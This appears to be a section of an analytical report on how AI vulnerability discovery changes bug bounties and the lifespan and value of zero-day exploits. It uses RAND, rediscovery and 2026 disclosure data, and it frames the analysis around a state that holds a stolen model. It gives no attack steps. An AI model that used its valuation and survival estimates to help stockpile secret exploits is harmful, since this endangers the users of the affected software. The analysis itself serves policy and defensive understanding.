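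### How AI-written reports changed the programmes

In spring 2026 Google raised its Android awards and cut those for Chrome. The Android maximum is now $1.5 million, for an exploit chain that needs no action from the user and survives a restart, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*. The same chain without that persistence earns up to $750,000. The old figures were $1 million and $500,000, according to HotHardware. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google was responding to a surge in the use of AI tools and wanted to favour types of flaw that are harder for those tools to detect. Google also narrowed what it would pay for in the Linux kernel, on which Android is built.

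In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* that some Chrome awards had gone back up. Google quadrupled the base award for memory corruption, a common type of flaw in which a program mishandles its own memory, to $2,000, and introduced awards of up to $20,000 for high-impact flaws (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). The base award must therefore have been $500 over the summer. In March 2025, a basic report of the same type of flaw could earn up to $7,000, or up to $25,000 in the most sensitive parts of the browser.

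Google's bounty cuts are consistent with basic memory flaws becoming plentiful while full phone chains stayed scarce, but they also reflect how much Google can now find without help. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an internal AI agent that found more than 500 flaws of one type in Google's own web applications. If Google's tools would have found a flaw next month anyway, an outsider's report only lets Google fix it a month sooner. The flaw is also worth less to attackers, because it will not last as long, but there is no reason to expect its value to them to fall by the same proportion as its value to Google.

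The Android increase is weaker evidence of scarcity because a higher maximum, like a broker's offer, costs nothing until somebody claims it. Apple's explanation does support scarcity, since it said its newest defences had made working exploits much harder and slower to develop.

Other programmes changed because of invalid reports. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software, for which it had paid between $100 and $31,337. Google said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It had already tightened the rules in March, after receiving reports that described imaginary ways to trigger a flaw or real bugs that no attacker could reach. It expects to give an update in early 2027.

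False reports can close a programme because checking them is expensive. Pesoli and colleagues estimate the cost of checking as the number of reports, times the hours each takes, times the reviewer's hourly cost. If each report takes an hour, a reviewer costs $100 an hour and one report in 20 is genuine, checking costs $2,000 for every genuine flaw, as much as Chrome's new base award. If only one in 100 is genuine, it costs $10,000. A company facing that cost might stop paying bounties even if real flaws were as hard to find as ever, so a closure may be evidence only that reviewers' time is scarce.

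The same is probably true of Apple's limit on the number of reports each researcher can submit. *Apple Caps Bug Bounty Program After AI Floods It With Fake Bugs* (Mitchell, 2026) attributes the news to the *Financial Times*. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme. *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Intel stopped paying altogether in September. One critical flaw could previously earn $100,000. The end of payments does not mean that attackers have lost interest in Intel's products.

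There is a more direct argument that flaws are abundant. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, adapt a method that biologists use to count animals. Two searches of equal effort look for flaws in the same software, and engineers remove whatever the first one finds before the second begins. If each search catches the same fraction of the flaws present, and they find n₁ and n₂ flaws, the number there at the start was:

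N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

If one search finds 80 flaws and a second finds 60 more after those are removed, the method estimates 320 in total. If the searches find 800 and then 720, the estimate is 8,000, because removing the first 800 only slightly reduced what the second search found. Both pairs of numbers are invented, and the authors work for HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes and sells help with managing flaws. Still, the method explains why a low price could make sense. Fixing one flaw among 8,000 hardly protects anyone, so a software maker has little reason to pay much for it. The estimate covers all the flaws a tool can find, however minor, and doesn't show how many could form part of a chain.

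### AI agents scored in bounty dollars

Some researchers have used bounties to put a dollar value on what AI can do. In *BountyBench* (2025), Zhang, Ji and colleagues collected 40 flaws from 25 real software systems. Each flaw had already earned a bounty of between $10 and $30,485. They tested AI agents on three kinds of task, which were finding a flaw, exploiting a flaw described to them, and repairing one. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

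OpenAI's Codex running the o3 model was the best agent at finding flaws. It found five, or 12.5%, worth $3,720 in bounties. Codex with a smaller model, o4-mini, was best at repsairing them, fixing 90%, worth $14,422. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at exploitation, with a 67.5% success rate. Exploitation is the closest of the three tasks to what a state would want, but the researchers put no dollar value on it. The totals also depend heavily on a few large awards, since the biggest bounty in the set was worth more than twice as much as all the flaws Codex with o4-mini repaired.

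Those models are now well out of date. In October 2026, Google paid $250,000 for a Chrome chain to XBOW, a company that builds AI tools for finding flaws. Cubbins reports that XBOW's researchers built the chain with an OpenAI model in six days. He calls the award a record, though it equals Google's largest of 2025. The award is about 67 times the best detection score in *BountyBench*, but the two are not directly comparable because XBOW's staff worked with the model and could choose their target. The case weakens the idea that AI can't build full chains. If other teams can repeat it, full chains may not stay scarce enough to earn the highest awards.

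Bounty payments are an unreliable measure of this kind of progress because the rates change. A model of constant ability that found the same basic Chrome flaw three times could have earned up to $7,000 in March 2025, $500 in the summer of 2026 and $2,000 that October.

Bounties are better suited to measuring what a model is worth to defenders, who benefit from each flaw they fix. Even so, they are a rough measure, because a bounty only has to be large enough to attract reports. Apple's $2 million award comes to less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 2.35 billion devices it helps protect. A report is also useful only if someone acts on it. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, has warned that the volume of AI discoveries is affecting how Google handles Android fixes.

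A state with a stolen model would want to keep its discoveries secret, and collecting a bounty means disclosing them. The state could also rank two models very differently from a defender. Suppose one model finds 100 basic Chrome flaws, none of which leads to a working attack, while another produces a single full chain. At October 2026 rates, the first would earn $200,000 in bounties and the second $250,000, so their scores would be close. A state that would otherwise have bought a Chrome chain at Crowdfense's prices would save $2 million to $3 million with the second model and nothing with the first.

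## How long zero-days survived before AI searched for them

A state that keeps its exploits secret can use each one only until somebody else finds the flaw or a change to the software breaks the exploit. This lifespan is hard to measure because the people who hold secret exploits rarely let anyone study them. The main measurements date from 2012 to 2017 and describe a period when people searched for flaws with automatic testing tools, but without AI models that could find flaws on their own.

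### One supplier's collection

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines the collection of an active exploit supplier under the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The data cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and omit another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

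For each exploit, the analysts looked for up to three dates: when BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, when the exploit became reliable enough to deliver, and when an outsider made the flaw public. To find the last date, each analyst spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching databases, mailing lists and the wider web. They counted a flaw as dead even if somebody had mentioned it as an ordinary error without noticing it was a security problem.

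| Status in March 2016 | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in software that its maker maintained | 66 |
| Still secret, in software that its maker had abandoned | 13 |
| Public, with a fix or security notice | 69 |
| Public, but not recognised as a security problem | 6 |
| Disclosed by BUSBY itself | 8 |
| Gone from current versions after a rewrite of the code | 21 |
| Uncertain or other | 24 |

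BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a reliable exploit, and 71% of its exploits took a month or less, though one took 955 days. Finding the flaw took about another month on average, according to the exploit developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed. Assuming a salary of $150,000 plus overheads, Ablon and Bogart estimated that the labour for both stages cost about $30,000 per exploit, not counting searches that found nothing. Governments at the time paid $50,000 to $100,000 for most of the exploits they bought.

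### Flaws that were still secret when the data ended

Averaging the lifetimes of only the dead exploits would underestimate how long exploits last, because the longest-lived ones are the most likely to still be secret and so be left out. Statisticians call a lifetime censored when its end hasn't been observed, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical trial.

Ablon and Bogart used Kaplan-Meier estimation, a standard method in medical research. For each age, they calculated the share of exploits that died, counting only those they could still observe at that age. An exploit that BUSBY found four years before the data ended, and that was still alive at the end, counts toward the estimates for its first four years and then drops out. Multiplying the shares that survived each period up to a given age gives the chance of reaching that age.

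This analysis covered 127 exploits with a known discovery date that were either still secret or had become public through an outsider. In their first year, 26 became public and the data ended for another five. Counting each of those five as half an exploit gives 26 out of 124.5, so 79.1% stayed secret. In the second year, 10 of the remaining 96 became public and the data ended for seven, so by the same method 89.2% stayed secret. Multiplying the two rates gives a 70.6% chance that an exploit stays secret for two years.

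A quarter of the exploits had died by 1.51 years and half by 5.07 years, while a quarter survived beyond 9.53 years. The last figure is fragile because only three exploits were still under observation at the start of the tenth year, and a single death among them took the estimated surviving share below a quarter.

The curve stops before every exploit has died, so it can't give the average lifetime on its own. Ablon and Bogart extended it by assuming that exploits die at a constant rate, which gave a life expectancy of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years.

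### From a life expectancy to a death rate

A constant death rate, h, gives the survival curve e^(−ht), the same curve used for Peter Williams's staged payments. With a life expectancy of 6.9 years, h is 1/6.9, or 0.145 per year. The share of exploits lost in the first year is 1 − e^(−0.145), or 13.5%. This is slightly below 14.5% because the rate applies only to exploits still alive, and their number falls during the year.

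The constant rate can be checked against what happened to BUSBY's exploits.

| Age | Surviving at h = 0.145 | Surviving in BUSBY's collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 87% | 79% |
| 2 years | 75% | 71% |
| 3 years | 65% | 63% |
| 5 years | 48% | 50% |
| 8 years | 31% | 33% |

The constant rate fits well from about the third year, but it misses many early deaths. BUSBY lost 21% of its exploits in the first year, which corresponds to an h of 0.23. Over the next four years, the rate was about half that. A likely reason is that other people find the easy flaws in any collection early, leaving the harder ones. The early rate matters for a stolen model because all the exploits it makes will be new.

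### Why the same study also gives 5.7%

Ablon and Bogart's best-known figure, that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year, is much lower than 13.5%. They imagined an organisation that reviews its whole stockpile every 365 days and discards the exploits that have become public. They calculated the share discarded at each review and took the median, 5.76%. With a review every 90 days, the median was 0.87%, and treating all 14 years as one period gave 40%.

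The 5.76% is low mainly because of what else was in the collection. It included exploits for abandoned software, exploits whose flaws had gone in a rewrite and exploits of uncertain status. In a typical review period, flaws that were secret and still present in maintained software made up only 48% of the total. Comparing the deaths with this group alone gives:

5.76 / (47.7 + 5.76) = 10.8%

That accounts for most of the gap, although the sum is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different years. The rest probably remains because BUSBY added some exploits partway through a period, so they had less than a year in which to die, and because a median gives little weight to the worst years.

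A valuation should use the death rate behind the 13.5%, with an allowance for the heavier losses in the first year, because a buyer wants to know how long a new exploit will last against software that people still maintain. The 5.7% is the share of a mixed collection that an agency can expect to discard at an annual review. Treating it as a death rate would make h 0.059 and the average lifetime 17 years, which is too long for a collection where half the exploits had died in about five years.

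### What the 6.9 years leaves out

An exploit can stop working while its flaw is still secret. The 6.9-year estimate excludes the 21 exploits whose flaws had disappeared from current software when its makers rewrote the code. The 63 deaths in the analysis and a rate of 0.145 imply about 434 years of observation in total, or 3.4 years per exploit. If the 21 had been under observation for the same average time, adding them would give:

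h = (63 + 21) / (434 + 72) = 0.17

The average lifetime would fall to about six years. The true effect could be much larger, because the developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed said most of their exploits died through code changes and fewer through rediscovery. If as many exploits died through code changes as through rediscovery, h would be 0.29 and the average lifetime would be 3.4 years. That is hard to reconcile with only 21 recorded deaths from code changes, though some of the exploits of uncertain status may also have died this way.

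Exploit chains should fail sooner than single exploits, since losing one flaw can disable the whole chain. If the flaws die independently, their death rates add up, so a chain of four flaws, each with a life expectancy of 6.9 years, would last 1.7 years on average unless its owner could replace the dead flaw. BUSBY's collection slightly supports this. Seven exploits, most of which combined different types of flaw, had an estimated life expectancy of 3.9 years, though the small sample leaves a wide confidence interval of 1.6 to 9.4 years.

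Zero-day deaths are not fully independent, because when one flaw becomes public, other researchers often search the code around it. BUSBY had 24 exploits that relied on flaws very close to ones that others disclosed, and fixes had disabled 13 of these exploits by March 2016. A state that used a model to find many flaws in one program could therefore lose several at once.

The collection is also a poor guide to phone exploits, which sell for the most. It was mostly Windows and Linux exploits, with three for Android and none listed for the iPhone. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant difference in lifetime between types of target, but each group had so few deaths that they could easily have missed a real difference.

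All the data came from a single supplier, whose skills and choice of targets may be unusual. Nine of its exploits relied on flaws it had bought from outside researchers. Two of these flaws disappeared when the code was rewritten, and the other seven lasted an average of 1.4 years. Nine cases are too few to establish that bought flaws generally last such a short time, but if they do, a state with its own model would gain longer-lasting exploits as well as saving the purchase price.

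Undisclosed rediscoveries also make lifetimes look too long. Another government or supplier could have found one of BUSBY's flaws without disclosing it. The exploit would still have worked, but BUSBY would have lost exclusivity without knowing, and the flaw would still appear in the data as secret.

### How often two people report the same flaw

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software makers' records, which are easier to obtain than a supplier's secrets. It covered 2,679 serious flaws reported in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of them. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL it was only two out of 57, but the project's records were incomplete. For example, two groups found Heartbleed, its most famous flaw, within days of each other, and OpenSSL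 credited only one.

These figures revise an original estimate of 15% to 20%, which The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) explains that the original estimate relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicate reports. Many of those duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Herr and Schneier also withdrew an attempt to apply their rates to flaws held by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, because there is no public description of those flaws.

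Herr and colleagues present their rates as annual and argue that RAND's 5.7% is too low. Their 12.7% nearly matches the 13.5% that follows from RAND's life expectancy, but this is partly luck because the two studies measured different things.

One difference is that people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public. Herr and colleagues could therefore observe rediscoveries only between the first report and the fix, which was often much less than a year. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Rediscovery may slow after that, or the fixes may have ended the count. For Android, the share of flaws rediscovered had reached 20.2% after three months. If rediscovery had continued at that pace, h would have been about 0.9, and others would have found 59% of the flaws within a year.

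Other biases push the rediscovery rate up. Many people search the same popular products with similar tools, and they tend to find the same easy flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of the next most severe had duplicates. The flaws an intelligence agency holds may be even harder to find. The second finder might be another agency, which would have its own reasons to keep the flaw secret.

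A little evidence comes from a real government stockpile. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked a set of NSA hacking tools that relied on five serious flaws. Herr and colleagues point out that somebody else had already found one of the five, or 20%, but the sample is tiny and the period is unknown.

### How long exploits last in use

Using an exploit gives its target a chance to discover it. *Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, measured how long attackers could use a flaw before the public learned of it. Bilge and Dumitraș searched records from real computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws, then checked which files had appeared before anyone disclosed the flaw. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average. According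 to eWeek, the records covered 11 million computers and the attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months.

An average of 312 days implies an h of 1.17, about eight times the rate in BUSBY's collection. The comparison is unfair because two features of Bilge and Dumitraș's method make the attacks look shorter-lived. They measured from the first attack they could see, which left out earlier attacks on other computers and any time the attacker held the exploit without using it. They also counted only flaws that somebody eventually disclosed, so an attack that was still secret in 2012 could not appear in their results. Ablon and Bogart's method allowed for exploits that were still secret.

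The developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed did not believe that customers had exposed any of their exploits by using them. But the developers did not know when or whether customers had used the exploits, so their opinion is weak evidence that using an exploit does not expose it.

Logan Brown, head of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days for both attack and defence, thought RAND's estimate was too long. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, he put the average shelf life closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. In BUSBY's collection, 63% of exploits were still secret after three years.

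Exodus's disclosure policy may explain part of the difference. In early 2016 the firm announced that it would start disclosing the flaws it supplied to defensive customers, after a 90-day delay. If Brown included those flaws, the policy would have shortened the average. Brown also said that fixes and disclosures had become much more common over the previous five years or so. If that's right, BUSBY's older exploits may have lasted longer than newer ones would. He gave no data, so his estimate is best treated as one experienced seller's impression.

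### The death rate each measurement implies

The table converts each measurement into a constant yearly death rate, h. When a measurement is the share lost in a year, h = −ln(1 − share).

| Measurement | Result | Implied h | Lost in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart: yearly review of the whole collection | 5.76% a year | 0.06 | 6% |
| Herr and colleagues: all four products | 12.7% | 0.14 | 13% |
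| Ablon and Bogart: life expectancy | 6.9 years | 0.145 | 13.5% |
| Ablon and Bogart: exploits in their first year | 21% | 0.23 | 21% |
| Herr and colleagues: Android | 21.9% | 0.25 | 22% |
| Ablon and Bogart: flaws bought from outsiders | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 50% |
| Brown's estimate in Motherboard | about 1 year | 1.0 | 63% |
| Bilge and Dumitraș: flaws in use | 312 days | 1.17 | 69% |

For exploits that a state holds in reserve, a rate between 0.15 and 0.3 is reasonable for this period. The low end counts only flaws that became public, and the high end allows for code changes disabling an equal number. For exploits in regular use, a rate near 1 is safer, though there is less evidence for it.

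The choice of rate matters less in the first year than the spread of rates suggests. If a state makes n exploits at an even pace over a year, and exploits stop working at a yearly rate of h, the number still working at the end is (n/h) × (1 − e^(−h)). With ten exploits, that is 9.3 at a rate of 0.145 and 6.3 at a rate of 1. The difference grows much larger once production stops. Two years later, the state would still have seven working exploits at the lower rate, but probably only one at the higher rate.

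## How AI discovery changes the lifespan of an exploit

How soon somebody else finds a secret flaw depends on how many people are searching the same code and how similar their searches are. AI has added searchers and made their methods more alike, so exploits should now have shorter lifespans, though there is less direct evidence of this.

### Why similar models find the same flaws

A researcher who has spent years on one program may notice a flaw that nobody else would think to look for. But two teams that run the same model over the same code start with the same knowledge and will probably try similar things. If the model easily finds a flaw for one team, it is likely to find it for the other.

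Suppose a program contains 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones. A single search with a model has a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding each hard one. A state runs one search, and then other people run their own with equally good models. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the overlap grows between the flaws the state found and those other people find.

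| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Found by the state | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| Still secret after one other search | 25 | 8.9 | 34 |
| Still secret after ten other searches | 0.05 | 8.1 | 8 |

The state's search finds only 6% of all the flaws, but the next search finds about 43% of the state's 59 flaws, because most of them are easy to find. After ten other searches, nearly all the flaws that remain secret are hard to find. A flaw that took unusual human insight to find is like the hard flaws in this example, so an exploit based on it should outlast most exploits from a model. Models can find hard flaws too, but these will be a small share of the flaws they find.

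A stolen model may be better than anything the public can use, in which case few others could find the same flaws at first. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of AI vulnerability research, estimate that openly released models match the security test scores of closed models about eight months later. If exploits died at a yearly rate of 0.3 for those eight months and 1.5 afterwards, a new exploit would last on average:

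(1 − e^(−0.3 × 0.67)) / 0.3 + e^(−0.3 × 0.67) / 1.5 = 1.15 years

The first term is the expected life during the eight months, and the second is the expected life after that, allowing for the exploits that have already died. If the rate had stayed at 0.3, the average life would have been 3.3 years.

The thief would also be competing with the model's developer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large US firms through Project Glasswing to search their own code and open-source software for vulnerabilities. Anyone who stole the model that month would have been searching Windows, Chrome and the iPhone's software with the same tool that Microsoft, Google and Apple were using.

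Flaws in obscure software should last longer because fewer people look for them. Closed software, whose maker keeps the source code private, is harder for outsiders to search, but the maker can run a model over the source. Lbath and colleagues find that software makers and projects published 2.8 times as many flaws in their own products in 2026 as in 2025, while third parties, such as outside researchers and bounty programmes, published 1.6 times as many. Private source code therefore helps an attacker mainly when the maker isn't searching it.

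### The half-day

In August 2026, d'Antoine of Margin Research proposed the name "half-day" for a still-secret exploit in software that advanced models search heavily. A half-day is technically a zero-day, but a buyer should assume it will not last as long as other zero-days. D'Antoine describes it as "halfway to n" before a researcher has even found it.

According to d'Antoine, many of the best exploit developers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they train models on the targets they know best. Those are the popular products that governments most want to break into.

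Once a flaw became public, buyers used to consider how much longer their exploit would be useful, since it might still work if the maker never fixed the version on their target's device. With a half-day, they have to consider this before they buy. They also run a greater risk of paying for an exploit they already have, or that a rival has too. D'Antoine expects the supply of half-days to swing quickly between glut and shortage, depending partly on which open models are best at the time.

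Ellis similarly treats loss of value over time as a cost to subtract from an exploit's worth. The discount depends on how long the buyer needs the exploit. For a buyer who wants two years of use and values each month equally, the expected working time is (1 − e^(−2h))/h years, where h is the annual death rate. This gives 1.74 years at the old rate of 0.145 and 0.86 years at a rate of 1. The exploit is still worth about half as much to this buyer as before, even though its life expectancy has fallen from 6.9 years to one. A buyer who needs it for a single operation next month loses much less, because even at a rate of 1 the exploit has a 92% chance of surviving the month.

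### Duplicate reports

When someone reports a flaw privately, the software's maintainers usually keep it secret while they prepare a fix, a period called an embargo. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, told other open-source maintainers in April 2026 that independent groups using AI models were reporting the same flaws before the embargo ended.

*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026) argues that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public model as already public, because a criminal could find it with a similar model and tell nobody. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat AI-found bugs this way. ROI AI, a firm that took part in the discussion, doubted that duplicate reports were common. It had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer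 replied that many maintainers had probably stopped answering invalid AI-written reports, so their silence was weak evidence that duplicates were rare.

The only number in the discussion came from Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, who said that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. A search found no rediscovery rate measured in 2026, so this impression is the nearest substitute. Lbath and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still cite RAND's 2017 figure of 5.7%.

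Bagnall's estimate implies a death rate that depends on how long each bug was open to a second report. If that was three months, h is −ln(1 − 1/3)/0.25, or about 1.6. If it was a year, h is about 0.4. Like the 2017 rediscovery rates, both figures are probably too high for the harder flaws that an agency would keep, but they also leave out anyone who found a bug and told nobody.

A hacking contest gives another small measure of overlap. At Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026, most contestants used AI agents to develop their attacks, according to the organiser, Trend Micro. Four teams attacked Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, and two of them used flaws that other contestants had already found. Five attacked OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. One of those failed and another used a known flaw, but Trend Micro judged most of the Codex flaws to be unique, though similar. In total, three of the eight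 teams that produced a flaw had a duplicate. Eight is a very small sample, and overlap was more likely because everyone had the same targets.

The clearest case involved PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The Hacker News reported that researchers at Wiz, Calif and OpenAI had found two serious flaws, and that details leaked two days before the planned disclosure in October 2026. Lbath and colleagues add that three parties had reported the same flaw within six weeks and that attackers were trying to exploit it before the embargo ended. A state keeping this flaw secret would have lost it within weeks of the first report. One case cannot show how often this happens, and this one attracted attention partly because so many people found the flaw at once.

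### Disclosure, repair and attack in 2026

Lbath and colleagues also looked for effects of AI in public records of software flaws. They used more than 300,000 CVE records, the standard catalogue entries for disclosed flaws, along with records of fixes and attacks.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed, January to October | 39,638 in 2025 | 89,749 |
| Share rated critical or high | 46% in 2025 | 56% from July to October |
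| Severe flaws at least ten years old, per month | 2025 rate | 6 to 11 times that rate from July to October |
| Median time from report to fix | 96–119 days, 2016–2025 | Within the same range |
| Median time from disclosure to listing as attacked | 2–5 days, 2022–2025 | Within the same range |

The increase in disclosures of old flaws matters to anyone who stockpiles exploits. In BUSBY's collection, exploits that survived their first year died at about half the first-year rate afterward, so age was a reason to expect an exploit to last. Age is a weaker reason if models can find flaws that people have missed for a decade. The evidence covers only part of the software market, because the age of a flaw is known for most Linux kernel records but only 2% to 3% of others. Most of the increase also reflects the general rise in disclosures, since the share of old flaws among those of known age rose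 by only 6 to 9 percentage points.

The records also cannot show how much of the rise AI caused. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records credit an AI system, but most records do not name any tool.

The time to fix comes from a sample of 1,417 advisories published by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software makers. This time matters because an exploit usually keeps working after someone else reports the flaw, until it is fixed. At a death rate of 0.145 a year, an exploit lasts nearly seven years, so an extra three or four months makes little difference. If others typically find the flaw within a year, those months become a substantial part of the exploit's life. Chrome's fixes are faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, and 16 to 26 days for reports that credit an AI system.

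Some flaws stay open much longer. When finders sent large batches of reports to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of them. An exploit may therefore still work after several people have learned of the flaw, but the exploit's owner no longer has exclusive knowledge of the flaw, and the target may be watching for attacks that use it.

Lbath and colleagues used the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws to measure the time to attack, which is how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its disclosure. They suggest that this time may be unchanged because defenders are coping with the extra flaws, or because attackers are not yet using AI enough for it to show up in the catalogue.

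*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites very different figures. Across 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits, the median time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. Most of that fall came before AI models were finding many flaws in real software. If the data group flaws by year of disclosure, the fall is exaggerated, because nobody could yet have observed a 771-day delay for a flaw disclosed in 2025. Lbath and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only attacks listed within 90 days, but their method cannot detect a decline in longer delays. Neither series measures how long a flaw stays secret before disclosure, which matters most to the owner of a zero-day.

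### Zero-day attacks on the Glasswing firms

Project Glasswing offers a more direct test because it gave a strong model to some software makers and not to others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 participating firms with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. The main comparison measures how much the growth in disclosures at the participating firms exceeded the growth at the Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026.

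Access to the model raised disclosures by about 120%, adding 36 flaws per firm each month to a starting average of 29. The number a typical firm credited to its own staff rose from about four a month to 32. High-impact flaws increased about two and a half times, so the firms were not just publishing trivial bugs. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

If these firms were finding flaws that attackers already held, the number of zero-day attacks on their products should eventually fall, but so far it has not. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers were already exploiting fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms, but Mosk attributes this to dilution by a larger number of disclosures. The participating firms have about four exploited zero-days a month between them, which is 1.1% of roughly 380 disclosures but 0.5% of 850.

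To test whether the number of attacks changed, Mosk compared the participants with 26 large firms outside China. The comparison ends in May 2026 because some of those firms may have gained access to the model in June. That leaves only two months after the launch, in which a rate of four zero-days a month would produce eight on average. Even at that rate, four or fewer would occur by chance about one time in ten, so a halving would be hard to detect. Mosk concludes that the data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

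Any effect would also take time to appear. Before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September 2026. An attacker with a stockpile can replace a lost exploit, so the number of attacks might not fall until the stockpile runs low. When a firm fixes a flaw that an attacker was holding but had never used, the fix doesn't show up in attack records. The study is therefore weak evidence that exploits still last as long as before.

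Many of the flaws the firms had found were still unfixed. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, and most were still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. An attacker's exploit for one of the undisclosed flaws may still work, but its owner can't know that the software's maker has already found the flaw.

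### New code, slow updates and the supply of easy flaws

Searching does not simply use up a fixed stock of flaws, because programmers keep adding new ones. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models the number of undiscovered flaws, U, as a pool that new code refills. Leaving out flaws that disappear through rewrites, the pool changes at the rate:

dU/dt = η − λU

Here η is the number of flaws that programmers add each year and λ is the rate at which searchers find each one. The pool of hidden flaws, U, settles at η/λ, where searchers find flaws as fast as programmers add them. If searchers become twice as effective, the pool eventually halves and each flaw stays hidden for half as long, but the number found each year returns to η. A state could keep making new exploits indefinitely, although each would be short-lived. The model is a simplification, and Faghani tested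 it by simulation, not against real data.

Before the pool settles, searchers may run out of easy flaws. They would then find the same flaws less often, so later exploits could last longer, but a state would find fewer of them. Earlier studies disagree about whether flaws run out. Lbath and colleagues cite one that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in flaws in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits. They see no sign in the 2026 records that old flaws are running out.

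When users update slowly, an exploit can remain useful after the maker has fixed the flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a fix for software on company computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Bagnall describes engineers whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades to cloud systems, while their own workstations update automatically. An exploit could therefore last far longer against the cloud systems than against the workstations. Once the fix is released, though, the exploit is an N-day and should no longer be valued at a zero-day price.

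### Death rates for 2026

No 2026 study measures how long secret exploits last, so any current death rate is a judgement. One way to update RAND's rate of 0.145 is to scale it by the rise in disclosures. If the pool of flaws has hardly changed but people are finding 2.3 times as many, the chance of finding any one flaw has risen about 2.3 times, which would raise the rate to 0.33. By June, the Glasswing firms were disclosing more than four times their 2025 average, which implies a rate of at least 0.58. Exploits also die when the code changes, which adds as much as 0.15, so the range is roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

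This scaling applies to an average flaw, but models mostly find easy ones. Bagnall's estimate, with its implied range of 0.4 to 1.6, supports higher rates for popular open-source software. The ranges below are judgements about single exploits made with an AI model and held in reserve. They combine the scaling, Bagnall's estimate and the expectation that fewer people search obscure products for flaws.

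| Target | Death rate, h | Average life | Lost in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers and popular open-source software | 0.8–2 | 6–15 months | 55–86% |
| Phones and desktop operating systems from the largest makers | 0.5–1.5 | 8–24 months | 39–78% |
| Network devices and other closed business software | 0.3–1 | 1–3.3 years | 26–63% |
| Obscure or specialised software | 0.15–0.4 | 2.5–6.7 years | 14–33% |

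An exploit based on a flaw that other models struggle to find belongs near the low end of its range. Exploits for network devices from Glasswing members such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks belong near the high end of theirs. Flaws in other makers' products may not stay undiscovered for long either. Mosk found that outside researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms.

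Exploit chains fail sooner than these rates suggest, because a chain breaks when any one of its flaws stops working. If a phone chain needs three flaws that fail independently at rates of 0.5 to 1.5 per year, it lasts three to eight months on average. A buyer who paid millions for the chain would then need the seller to repair or replace it. A state with its own model might be able to replace the broken link itself, so shorter lifespans could make the model more useful to the state even as each chain becomes worth less.

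## What a model produces and what each exploit costs

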